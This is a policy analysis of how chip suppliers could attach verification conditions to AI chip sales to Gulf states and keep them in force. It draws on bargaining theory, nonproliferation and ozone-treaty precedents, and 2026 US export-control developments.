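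A small Ascend cluster can also be valuable for the work a government least wants outsiders to see. A security service might need only a thousand or two chips to search camera footage or run a private language model, and Huawei could plausibly deliver that many. The service would then have a system that Washington could not cut off, and the national AI company could still accept inspectors at the big American-supplied sites. A full-scope condition with a low threshold would remove that option. With a threshold of 12 million TPP, the service could keep up to 1,500 950DTs uninspected.

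Supplier states should judge a Huawei bid by how many chips the company can deliver, and when. They can ask the buyer for a signed contract and a delivery date before improving their own offer. Any counter-bid should carry the same verification condition as other sales, since dropping it would show other buyers that they can avoid verification by approaching Huawei.

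## Choosing when to bring the Gulf states into the negotiation

Leaving the Gulf states out would probably make a compute agreement between the United States and China easier to reach but harder to keep. The new Gulf campuses have few working chips so far, so Gulf signatures would add little now but will add more as the campuses fill up. Getting those signatures now would also take large concessions, because both powers are courting the campuses' owners. The best time to bring the Gulf states in depends on how much computing power they have beyond the two powers' control, and on what they could gain by refusing to join.

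### What a new party does to a bargain

A deal is possible only if some set of terms leaves every party better off than no deal would. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that negotiators can choose the parties as well as the issues, and that adding a party can make such terms possible or rule them out.

One of Sebenius's examples is the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain. The owner and the buyer both dislike risk, but the buyer dislikes it more. To use invented numbers, suppose the business is worth 100 on average. The owner deducts 10 for the risk and would sell for 90, while the buyer deducts 25 and would pay only 75, so there is no sale. If the buyer brings in two identical partners who share the business equally, their combined deduction falls to a third of 25. Together they can offer almost 92, which is enough for the owner to sell.

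The business example works because the partners can divide the risk. The parties to a compute agreement could likewise divide the cost of an inspectorate, but each would still face the full danger of someone secretly training a prohibited model, however many governments had signed. Sebenius also warned that extra parties bring complexity, transaction costs and a greater need for information, all of which the business example leaves out.

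### How the Gulf could raise the cost

If the three Gulf states joined the talks separately and every party had to agree, the number of vetoes would rise from two to five. A state without a formal veto can also win concessions once the others need its signature. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their carbon sinks, such as forests, before they would ratify. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that granting this credit increased participation but weakened the treaty.

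The Gulf states are rich, so they would probably ask for guaranteed chip deliveries, security promises or a vote instead of cash. Offering all three states the same terms could give some of them more than they need to join. If they would join for benefits worth 1, 2 and 6, a uniform offer has to be worth 6 to each, or 18 in total, while separate deals would total 9.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, used this reasoning to explain how the superpowers brought states into the NPT. The treaty's standard terms were enough for states that gave up little by joining. States with more to lose also needed individual promises or threats, and the superpowers excluded and punished those that demanded too much. South Korea was in the second group. When it planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, the United States threatened to stop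 supplying an American reactor under construction there and promised to maintain its military presence, and South Korea gave up the plant.

The Gulf states also depend on American technology and protection, so a similar mix could work on them. But Verdier's model assumes that everyone knows how much each state would lose by joining. In practice, Abu Dhabi could exaggerate its objections to get a better offer, and Riyadh would then ask for the same. Offering both states the same terms requires larger concessions at the start but removes this reason to delay.

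The negotiators would also have to decide whose allowance Gulf computing counts against. Humain's 84-MW programme includes 50 MW for an American customer. Counting chips by location would put all 84 MW under Saudi Arabia's allowance, while counting them by customer would put at least 50 MW under the United States' allowance. China would object to the first method, because American companies could exceed the US limit by renting chips in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia might object to the second if it wanted to reserve that capacity for its own companies later.

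The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, limited both each country's production and its consumption. Barrett defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A compute agreement could similarly require the host country to report all the computing done on its territory, and count each training run toward the total of the customer's home country. Checking who really owns each customer would then be essential.

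The hardest drawback to control may be competition between the two powers for the Gulf's favour. Sebenius cites Malta's bargaining with Britain in 1971, when the new Maltese government threatened to close the British bases. Malta was small, but its harbour was valuable to more than one side, and Britain and its NATO allies eventually agreed to pay about three times the old rent.

Gulf governments are in a similar position. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes a region whose importance to the United States no longer rests only on oil, shipping lanes and bases. The Week reports that Chinese companies have spent nearly a decade expanding their role in the Gulf's digital infrastructure. Al-Monitor notes that the UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026)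 describes the same situation in Southeast Asia, where the United States and China compete for AI partners while they look for ways to manage the technology's risks.

### How the Gulf could lower the cost

Gulf money would be of limited help, because lack of money is not what keeps the United States and China from agreeing. The Gulf states could easily finance a fund for poorer members of a compute agreement, similar to the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, but the United States and China could afford one too. According to Barrett, contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. That is less than a tenth of the price of Stargate UAE.

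A Gulf state could also host the talks or the inspectorate. Qatar has experience as a mediator, but both it and the UAE have American forces on their soil and have joined Washington's AI supply-chain partnership, so Beijing may not regard either as neutral. Geneva would be an easier choice. The hosting role might be more useful as a concession to the Gulf, because it would bring the host prestige and jobs without a vote over the rules.

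A Gulf test site would be more useful. Neither the United States nor China will want the other's inspectors to practise in its frontier laboratories, so they could first test chip counts, location checks and records of computing use at a Gulf data centre, preferably one that also had some Huawei chips. Washington would have to approve what Chinese inspectors could see of the American equipment, and success at an ordinary commercial site would not prove that the methods work at OpenAI or DeepSeek. Still, the test could settle many practical disputes, and the host would not have to be a party to the agreement.

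Including the Gulf states would help most by reducing the fear that restricted work would move there. MIRI staff list several ways countries outside an agreement can weaken it. Companies can move research to those countries, researchers can emigrate, and less careful firms can undercut competitors that pay for compliance. Members also have to spend money monitoring the countries outside. These problems make governments reluctant to join, because a state that accepts limits may fall behind one that does not.

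This argument assumes that companies could move to the Gulf without their home governments stopping them. Since the United States and China could regulate their own companies there, the danger comes mainly from chips owned by Gulf companies, from customers in other countries, and from home governments that choose not to monitor their companies closely.

### When a threat to withhold trade is believable

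Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. The Kyoto Protocol failed to do all three at once. Trade restrictions could help by keeping business from moving to non-members and by making it costly to stay outside. Threats to impose them are credible only if the countries making the threats would be willing to carry them out. Harsher restrictions put more pressure on the target but are often less credible.

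In 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on American exports after the United States ignored a World Trade Organization ruling against its steel tariffs. The targets included Florida citrus, and a presidential election was less than a year away. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Climate penalties are harder to use. In Barrett's example, banning a large seller of emission permits from the market would raise the price for countries that need to buy them, so those countries might oppose the penalty.

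A refusal to sell chips to the Gulf also hurts the countries that impose it. Nvidia loses sales, and American cloud companies lose sites they want. If the United States had accepted a cap at home, it would have a reason to bear those losses, because the chips it withheld could otherwise help others get around the cap. Without a cap, no restricted work could move abroad, and the United States would be giving up business to enforce rules that did not yet exist. A condition on chip sales would therefore be less believable before the agreement than after it.

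Barrett also asks who has the right to decide what another country must do, and warns that restrictions that support an unfair agreement may provoke retaliation. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already large, but that retaliation may break up a small one. The Gulf states could do little to retaliate against the United States and China together. If Washington acted alone, however, Beijing could support the Gulf states in refusing the condition and punish American partners that enforced it.

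### Whether the two powers share an interest

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why two rivals might enforce such a rule together. The United States and the Soviet Union both learned that an ally with nuclear weapons became harder to manage. France weakened NATO's unity, and China broke with Moscow. Each therefore had a reason to keep nuclear weapons from its own allies as well as the other's. Working together let them share the burden of enforcement and gave each some assurance that the other was not taking advantage of its restraint.

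Coe and Vaynman add that the superpowers could coerce only a few states. Most others had to comply willingly, because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one in which everyone had the bomb. The theory therefore holds only if the superpowers share an interest in nonproliferation, most other states consent and few hold out.

The last condition probably holds for AI chips, since few countries can pay for a gigawatt campus. The first does not hold yet, because Washington sees chips in Abu Dhabi as a way to strengthen an alliance and no Gulf state has used advanced AI in a way that alarmed its protector. An incident could change that, such as a Gulf company selling access to a model that then attacked American or Chinese computer networks.

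In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the political scientist Julia Macdonald asked whether the theory could be extended beyond the Cold War's two superpowers, and whether China would want to cooperate as the Soviet Union had. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputed the theory's account of why the superpowers cooperated. He argued that they did so mainly because each had become vulnerable to the other's missiles and wanted to stabilise Europe, where Moscow's chief worry was West Germany. If Nuti is right, the United States and China will enforce a condition on the Gulf only after they have become seriously afraid of each other's AI, and they would negotiate limits for themselves first.

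A supplier may set aside even a shared interest when it needs the buyer. In the same forum, Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being". The United States needed Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, just as it needs Gulf bases in a conflict with Iran.

China's record as a nuclear supplier is not encouraging either. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia or China presses customers to accept the strictest safeguards, and notes that both had agreed to help with Egypt's planned reactor at El Dabaa even though Egypt had refused the Additional Protocol. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes great-power rivalry as a growing threat to the whole non-proliferation system.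 In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) expects more suppliers to enter the market and compete harder for buyers when no cartel regulates transfers. Huawei's small offers abroad may be the start of the same process in the chip market.

### What drew countries into the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty is the best example of trade restrictions helping an agreement become universal. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban their import, to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies or credits for equipment that would help non-members produce them.

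The 1987 text barred only developing countries in the treaty from exporting to non-members, starting in 1993. The amended article, also published by UNEP, extended the ban to all members. Negotiators considered a further ban on goods that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. Experts judged it not feasible, according to Barrett. A ban on services produced with uninspected chips would face the same problem, because a customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answer where the model was trained.

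The financial help came later, in 1990, when the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in the late 1990s, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified.

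Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive to join and comply, even though members never had to impose it. The threat was believable because the ban would have kept production from moving to non-members. South Korea, which joined in 1992, fits this explanation because it exported cars and appliances to countries that were about to restrict them. China and India fit it less well, because they had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, and both waited for the fund before joining.

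*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster. This supports the view that access to markets mattered, though governments that want trade agreements may also be more willing to sign environmental ones. Barrett also points out that the problem was unusually easy to solve. Every country stood to lose from a damaged ozone layer, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones.

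The trade ban probably worked on countries that depended on foreign markets, while the fund worked on large countries that could do without those markets. The Gulf states resemble the first group, since they import every advanced chip. China has its own chips and a huge home market, so threatening Gulf supply would not bring it in without concessions. A compute agreement would also mostly lack the treaty's commercial advantage, because Nvidia has no substitute product to sell to a buyer that refuses inspection.

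Two details of Article 4 would suit the Gulf. Members may trade with an outsider if they have determined that it fully complies with the rules and it has submitted its data. Under a similar clause, Abu Dhabi could buy chips by accepting inspection without becoming a party, so it would have no vote or veto. The amended article also treats a country as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. If a compute agreement did the same for chips, a government that refused stricter inspection rules could keep receiving older models but not the newest ones. That would avoid a stalemate like the one over the Additional Protocol.

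### A bargain with and without the Gulf

Suppose an agreement that covered all large-scale AI computing would be worth $100 billion to the United States and China together, and that limits and inspections would cost them $80 billion. Each percentage point of the world's AI computing power that remained beyond the agreement's reach would reduce the benefit by $4 billion, because some prohibited work would move there. These values are invented. If the three Gulf states act as one party and control g per cent of the world's computing power, a deal without them leaves the two powers with

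20 − 4g

which falls to zero when g reaches 5.

A deal with the Gulf avoids that loss, but it costs $5 billion in longer talks and extra inspections, plus a payment r that persuades the Gulf to sign. It leaves the two powers with

15 − r

In the earlier example of a 1-GW campus, joining was worth $14 billion to the Gulf government. If it can get American chips whether or not it joins, refusing is worth $20 billion, so it needs a payment of $6 billion to join. If Washington and Beijing are also competing for its loyalty with offers worth another $12 billion, which would end once everyone had signed, it needs $18 billion. If suppliers withhold the chips unless it joins, refusing is worth only $5 billion and no payment is necessary.

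| Gulf share of world compute | Gulf's position | Payment needed ($ billion) | Left for the two powers without the Gulf | Left for them with the Gulf | Effect of adding the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Free supply and rival offers | 18 | 16 | −3 | Destroys a deal |
| 1% | Free supply | 6 | 16 | 9 | Makes a deal less valuable |
| 8% | Free supply and rival offers | 18 | −12 | −3 | No deal either way |
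| 8% | Free supply | 6 | −12 | 9 | Creates a deal |
| 8% | Chips withheld | 0 | −12 | 15 | Creates a better deal |

The first row is closest to the situation in late 2026. The Gulf's capacity is small and the United States and China are both making it offers, so the two powers would do better to leave it out of the negotiation. In the fourth row, its share has grown and the rival offers have stopped, and the two powers cannot reach a worthwhile deal without it. The competition for the Gulf has to end as well, because growth alone would lead to the third row, where no agreement is possible.

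The Gulf would need years to become indispensable by size alone. If Nvidia makes 8 million processors a year, as in the earlier comparison with Huawei, a 1-GW campus would account for 4 per cent of one year's output and a smaller share of all chips in use.

But the loss may not grow smoothly with the Gulf's share. QAI's allowance of 100,000 chips is barely more than 1 per cent of a year's output, yet it could complete the illustrative frontier run in about four months. If one such run would do $24 billion of damage to the agreement, the two powers would be left with a loss of 4 as soon as a customer they could not control had access to a cluster of that size. Under a cap on frontier training, the date the first large Gulf-owned cluster starts operating therefore matters more than the region's share of world compute.

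### Three possible sequences

**The two powers agree first.** Washington and Beijing would settle the limits and inspection rules, then refuse chips to any large buyer that did not accept them. Only those two could block the agreement, though Taiwan and South Korea would have to help if one of the powers wavered. MIRI favours an early start by the major economies, partly because they can pay for monitoring when it costs the most. The Gulf states could still win concessions afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967, but other countries won stronger wording on peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks before the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

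This order is risky because the two powers commit themselves before they know what the Gulf will do. At a Gulf share of 8 per cent with free supply, they gain 9 if the Gulf joins and lose 12 if it refuses, so they should sign first only if they are at least 57 per cent confident that it will join. Withholding chips lowers that figure to 44 per cent. They could avoid the risk by having the agreement take effect only once the Gulf had signed, but that would give the Gulf a veto.

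Gulf buyers would also hurry to import chips under their existing American approvals while the powers were negotiating. Without an interim limit on these imports, a long negotiation would remove much of the pressure on them.

**The Gulf joins from the start.** This would make the rules look less like an order from the United States and China, and the negotiators would learn early about problems such as military sites. But any of the three parties could hold up the agreement if it required consensus. In the fourth row of the table, splitting the remaining $9 billion equally would give the Gulf another $3 billion on top of its $6 billion payment. In a real negotiation, it would probably ask for guaranteed deliveries, a generous allowance and a vote on later changes. India, Brazil and other countries planning large data centres would then ask why they had no seat.

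Consulting the Gulf states without giving them a vote would provide most of the information with fewer drawbacks. They could comment on inspection procedures and offer a test site while the two powers negotiated the limits.

**Suppliers act before any US-China agreement.** The United States could put verification into its next Gulf licences and ask its allies to do the same. China could not block this, but it could call the condition American containment and encourage Huawei to bid. Washington would have to persuade each allied supplier, and a new administration could drop the policy. The Gulf states could win fewer concessions than as founding members, because a campus built on Huawei's Ascend chips would be a poor replacement. Their best argument against the condition would be that it referred to an inspectorate and rules that did not exist.

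This order preserves the suppliers' influence while most of the chips are still undelivered, but it could make a later agreement harder to reach if China concluded that Washington had written the inspection rules for its own benefit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American chip restrictions were already straining relations by the November summit.

| Sequence | Who can block | What the Gulf can extract | Main danger |
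|---|---|---|---|
| The two powers agree first | The United States and China | Minor changes, a hosting role and equal treatment with other buyers | Chips arrive before the condition does |
| The Gulf joins from the start | The two powers and, under consensus, each Gulf state | Guaranteed chips, a larger allowance and a vote | No agreement, or a weak one |
| Suppliers act first | The US government; other suppliers for the parts they control | Exemptions and delay, helped by any Huawei bid | China rejects the rules as American |

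A combination of the first and third sequences looks best. Washington could start by attaching a modest promise to new licences. The buyer's government would declare its large clusters now and agree that, if the United States and China later adopted a compute agreement, further deliveries would depend on its accepting the same inspections as American sites. Limiting the promise to those inspections is important because no government should be expected to accept unknown rules written by others. The arrangement could begin without an international inspectorate or China's approval.

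The two powers would then negotiate the limits themselves, consulting the Gulf states but giving them no veto. They should open formal talks with all three Gulf states after agreeing on a draft but before either power ratifies it. The Gulf states could still obtain practical changes at that point, and the powers could still change their minds if they learned that the Gulf states meant to refuse.

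Humain's next large order and the review of G42's approval, due by 6 April 2027, are the obvious opportunities to seek the interim promise. Qatar's allowance is already agreed, but it might make the promise in return for more chips or the chance to host the inspectorate. If the first large Gulf-owned cluster is likely to start operating before Washington and Beijing have a draft agreement, they should bring the cluster's home government into the talks earlier and accept that it will want more in return for signing.

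## Keeping the condition in force after the chips arrive

A Gulf government that accepted inspectors to get its chips could later send the inspectors home and keep the chips. After delivery, a supplier can withhold only what the buyer still wants, such as newer chips, spare parts, software support, permission to buy more, and access to American AI models. Losing these does little harm in the first months and more as the chips age, so the condition is weakest just after a large delivery.

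### What a supplier can still withhold

Withholding spare processors would give a supplier little leverage. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, the 1-GW campus would lose about 1,440 of its 320,000 processors a year, and after four years without replacements more than 98 per cent would still work. The buyer could cover those losses by storing 6,000 spares. Cables, pumps and power supplies also fail, but many companies make them.

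The chips would also keep running without Nvidia's help, because CUDA and the drivers stay on the servers, though the operator would lose security fixes, engineers' advice and support for new kinds of model. Nvidia is now also using software to monitor customers. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and network delays to estimate whether they are at authorised sites.

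Nvidia has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. An operator with something to hide could presumably disconnect the tool. Nvidia would notice the missing data, but its main remedy would be to refuse further sales and support.

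Approved status matters mostly because it lets an operator buy more chips later. Nvidia already uses status this way by requiring cloud providers to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If G42 lost its American approval, its lenders and customers would also doubt that it could keep its hardware up to date.

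Access to American AI models is the quickest thing to cut off. If OpenAI and Microsoft stopped serving Abu Dhabi's government, officials and residents trying to renew licences would notice the same day. The government could switch to an open Chinese model within weeks or months, so the threat is useful in a short dispute but would lose force in a long one.

### How the supplier's leverage changes

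Once the chips have arrived, the supplier's main remaining leverage is the next generation of chips. The computing capacity of a campus with a fixed power supply depends on how much computing it gets from each watt. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a fleet that is *t* years old provides about 1/1.4ᵗ as much computing as a new one that uses the same power.

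| Time | Old fleet's computing power, relative to a new 1-GW fleet | Share of up-to-date capacity lost in a cut-off | Old chips needed to match the new fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | None | 100% | – |
| Just after delivery | 100% | 0% | 1 GW |
| One year | 71% | 29% | 1.4 GW |
| Two years | 51% | 49% | 2.0 GW |
| Four years | 26% | 74% | 3.8 GW |

These figures overstate the pressure on a buyer that would have kept its chips for four or five years anyway, but understate it when chips improve faster than the long-run trend. Humain's two phases imply that computing power per megawatt rose about 2.4 times between Nvidia's B300 and Rubin processors. If progress continued at that pace, a year-old fleet would provide only 42 per cent as much computing power per megawatt as a new one.

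A supplier can avoid the sudden drop in leverage by delivering in instalments. When Stargate UAE has its first 200 MW, four fifths of the 1-GW phase will still need chips. If each instalment depended on a satisfactory inspection of the previous one, the supplier would keep a large undelivered order as leverage until construction ended.

But the fleet remains at least as dangerous as it loses value. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed, 320,000 B300s could perform the illustrative training run of 10²⁷ operations in 18 days, and could still do so four years later. The first 200 MW of chips alone could do it in three months. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, after two years the full fleet could train an equally capable model in two days. The supplier's leverage therefore grows too late to prevent the first breach.

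### Whether a state could live off its stock

Belfield claims that AI chips are hard to stockpile, which is true for a state that wants to keep up with the leaders. To match a new 1-GW fleet after four years, it would need another 2.8 GW of old chips, which would cost about $85 billion at Stargate UAE's price. It could save electricity by leaving the extra chips in boxes, but they would lose value while earning nothing.

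The claim is weaker for the Gulf states, because their planned campuses are large enough to serve as stockpiles. If the UAE filled all 5 GW with chips and then received no new ones for four years, it would still have as much computing power as a new 1.3-GW campus. That would be a poor return on the investment, but the computing power would be enough for a country of its size to run most of the AI services it wanted.

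How long a state could manage without new chips depends on what it uses them for. A company competing to train the best models would suffer within a year. A government that could accept half the computing power of an up-to-date rival could go about two years without new chips, and one that could accept a quarter could go about four. A security service searching camera footage might not need better chips until the old ones wore out. A government that wanted to complete one prohibited training run would need its existing chips for only a few weeks.

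A compute agreement that successfully capped everyone's training runs would make old chips useful for longer, because a rival with newer chips could not use them to train a larger model. The rival would still save electricity and answer users more cheaply, but the old chips would fall behind more slowly than the table suggests. Suppliers should therefore not count on obsolescence to enforce a strict cap.

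### Tarapur and the cost of adding a condition late

The United States once tried to impose full-scope safeguards on a customer it had promised to supply. A 1963 agreement committed it to providing enriched uranium for 30 years to India's two American-built reactors at Tarapur, and India accepted safeguards on those reactors. In March 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports and gave existing customers about two years to comply.

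India refused to open its other facilities, arguing that Congress could not change an international agreement by passing a domestic law. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, rejected two fuel shipments. Carter overruled it. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted better relations with India. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel, but the law required both chambers to object, and the Senate allowed it by two votes.

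In 1982 the Reagan administration settled the dispute by arranging for France to supply the fuel under the existing safeguards. After France adopted the full-scope rule, China and then Russia supplied Tarapur. India therefore kept its reactors running without accepting the new condition, although the safeguards at Tarapur survived. The dispute also left India determined never to depend on one supplier again. Its 2007 nuclear agreement with the United States included American support for a strategic fuel reserve, so the attempt to add a condition late had encouraged India to stockpile.

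A late condition would probably work less well on chips than on reactors, because a data centre needs no refuelling. Qatar is the Gulf state most likely to repeat India's argument, since Washington has already agreed to its chip allowance through 2028. If Washington made some of those chips conditional on inspections that the deal did not mention, it would look like a broken promise. The interim promise proposed for new licences would avoid this, because the buyer would know before delivery that inspections might follow. Suppliers also need to agree on the condition before any of them announces it, or another supplier may take the order, as France did.

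### What Washington did in November 2026

A buyer deciding whether to break its promise will look at how suppliers have treated others. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). BIS's new licence requirements had been in force for a week, and it was unclear whether the halt would end once the companies worked out how to comply.

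The halt shows how quickly a supplier can act before delivery. BIS did not have to reject any orders, because Nvidia was apparently unwilling to risk breaking the new rule. Cloud providers that already had chips were in a stronger position, with 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*.

The rule is weaker evidence that Washington would act against a Gulf partner. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), it was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Without the scandal, the rule might have come later or been milder. It also appears to have left the UAE's approved entities with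 licence-free access.

American policy on sales to China is harder to reconcile with a firm condition. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

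If all of these were H200s, which match the H100 in operations per second, together they could do slightly more 8-bit operations per second than the whole 1-GW campus of B300s. But the records describe the sales as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore only weak evidence of what China received, though they do suggest what Washington was willing to allow.

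The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was following its own rules, which it had changed in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face delays, and sales of a product to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and buyers had to screen their remote users. The rule took effect on the day it was published, with no advance notice or public comment.

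A Gulf government could use this policy to object to inspections. Alibaba could apply for H200s in Beijing by promising security measures and customer checks, without admitting an international inspector. If it wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Riyadh, BIS would presume that the application should be denied. The United States could reply that the Gulf gets newer chips and that the January rule was meant to protect the US technological lead. But once a compute agreement exists, it could not credibly demand inspections in Riyadh while selling hundreds of thousands of chips to uninspected sites in China.

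Mast's disclosure also shows one way to discourage secret exemptions. The committee described it as the most detailed in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, which normally keeps such records confidential. Congress could make a similar disclosure if BIS quietly waived inspections for G42 or Humain. But the tables, dated 11 May, became public six months later, and a buyer could install a large shipment in that time.

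### Three bills that could make the controls harder to reverse

In December 2026 Congress was close to passing three chip bills as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version included the first bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach all three, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December the final text was unpublished and the bills were not law.

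| Bill | Main provisions | What it would do for a Gulf condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences for advanced chips | Little directly, but Congress could use a similar review for waivers |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Would provide records of chips in the Gulf |
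| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | Would keep the Huawei alternative weak |

The Chip Security Act would help inspectors most, but its requirements are loose. The version that a House committee approved in March gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, as Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Periodic audits alone would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that an operator could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The mechanism would also be designed to find diverted chips, whereas verifying a compute agreement requires knowing what the chips that stay in place are doing.

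The MATCH Act could make China less willing to join an agreement. In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A law that weakened Huawei would help suppliers enforce a condition on the Gulf without China, but it might also make it harder to get China to participate, which would remove Huawei as an alternative altogether.

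### Whether revenue and alliances will erode the condition

Companies that lose sales will lobby for exceptions. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip bill from the defence act. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were lobbying to remove or soften the new provisions. A late change to the MATCH Act would let equipment makers service restricted tools in China with American permission, instead of banning such servicing outright. This would benefit the Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

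The Gulf could give Nvidia even more reason to lobby. Faisal puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue from less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. Humain's GPU loan implies that the processors for a 1-GW campus would cost about $12 billion. The American companies that rent space in the Gulf would also want deliveries to continue, so they too would ask for leniency.

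But lobbying did not keep the three bills out of the negotiations over the final act. Lawmakers from both parties supported them, and at a hearing on 3 December Senator Jim Banks challenged Huang for claiming to favour a bill that Nvidia had fought. Nvidia had also halted shipments and begun to require tracking before Congress forced it to. Serious legal penalties can make a company cautious even when it would prefer to sell.

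Alliance politics is the greater danger. Carter overruled his own regulator within months of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and a president who needed Emirati air bases during another war with Iran could do the same with chips. Putting the condition in a statute would not help much if the statute let the president waive it. Congress could provide that a waiver lapses after 30 days unless both chambers approve it. Under the 1978 law, Carter's waiver stood unless both chambers objected.

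Shared rules would add some protection. The United States needed three years to get India's waiver through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At the improvement rate used here, a buyer whose chips were delayed that long would end up with about two thirds less capacity than up-to-date chips would provide. Taiwan's export law could provide a further check.

A condition written into both American law and an agreement with other suppliers could probably survive ordinary lobbying. It would be much less likely to survive a war in which Washington needed the buyer's help. A condition only in BIS regulations might survive neither, since BIS loosened its controls on China in January and on the UAE in July, then tightened those on overseas data centres in November.

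### Responding to a breach

The response to a breach has to come before a prohibited training run can finish. The full-scope clause drafted for the imagined buyer allows 30 days to explain a discrepancy, but the 1-GW fleet could complete the illustrative run in 18 days. At the largest sites, operators should have to switch off, within three days, any chips whose use they cannot explain.

| What inspectors find | Response | Sign that the response has failed |
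|---|---|---|
| A late inventory or small errors | The buyer corrects it within a week and sends in a random sample of chips | It misses a second deadline or sends the wrong chips |
| A refused visit, or chips missing from their declared site | The operator switches off the affected halls, and suppliers hold the next instalment | Electricity use does not fall, or a supplier ships anyway |
| No satisfactory explanation after 30 days | Suppliers suspend the operator's approved status, software support and access to American models | A related company orders the chips instead, or BIS grants individual licences |
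| A hidden cluster or a prohibited training run | All supplier states stop deliveries to the country, and members forbid their companies to rent chips there | Another supplier fills the order, as France did for Tarapur |
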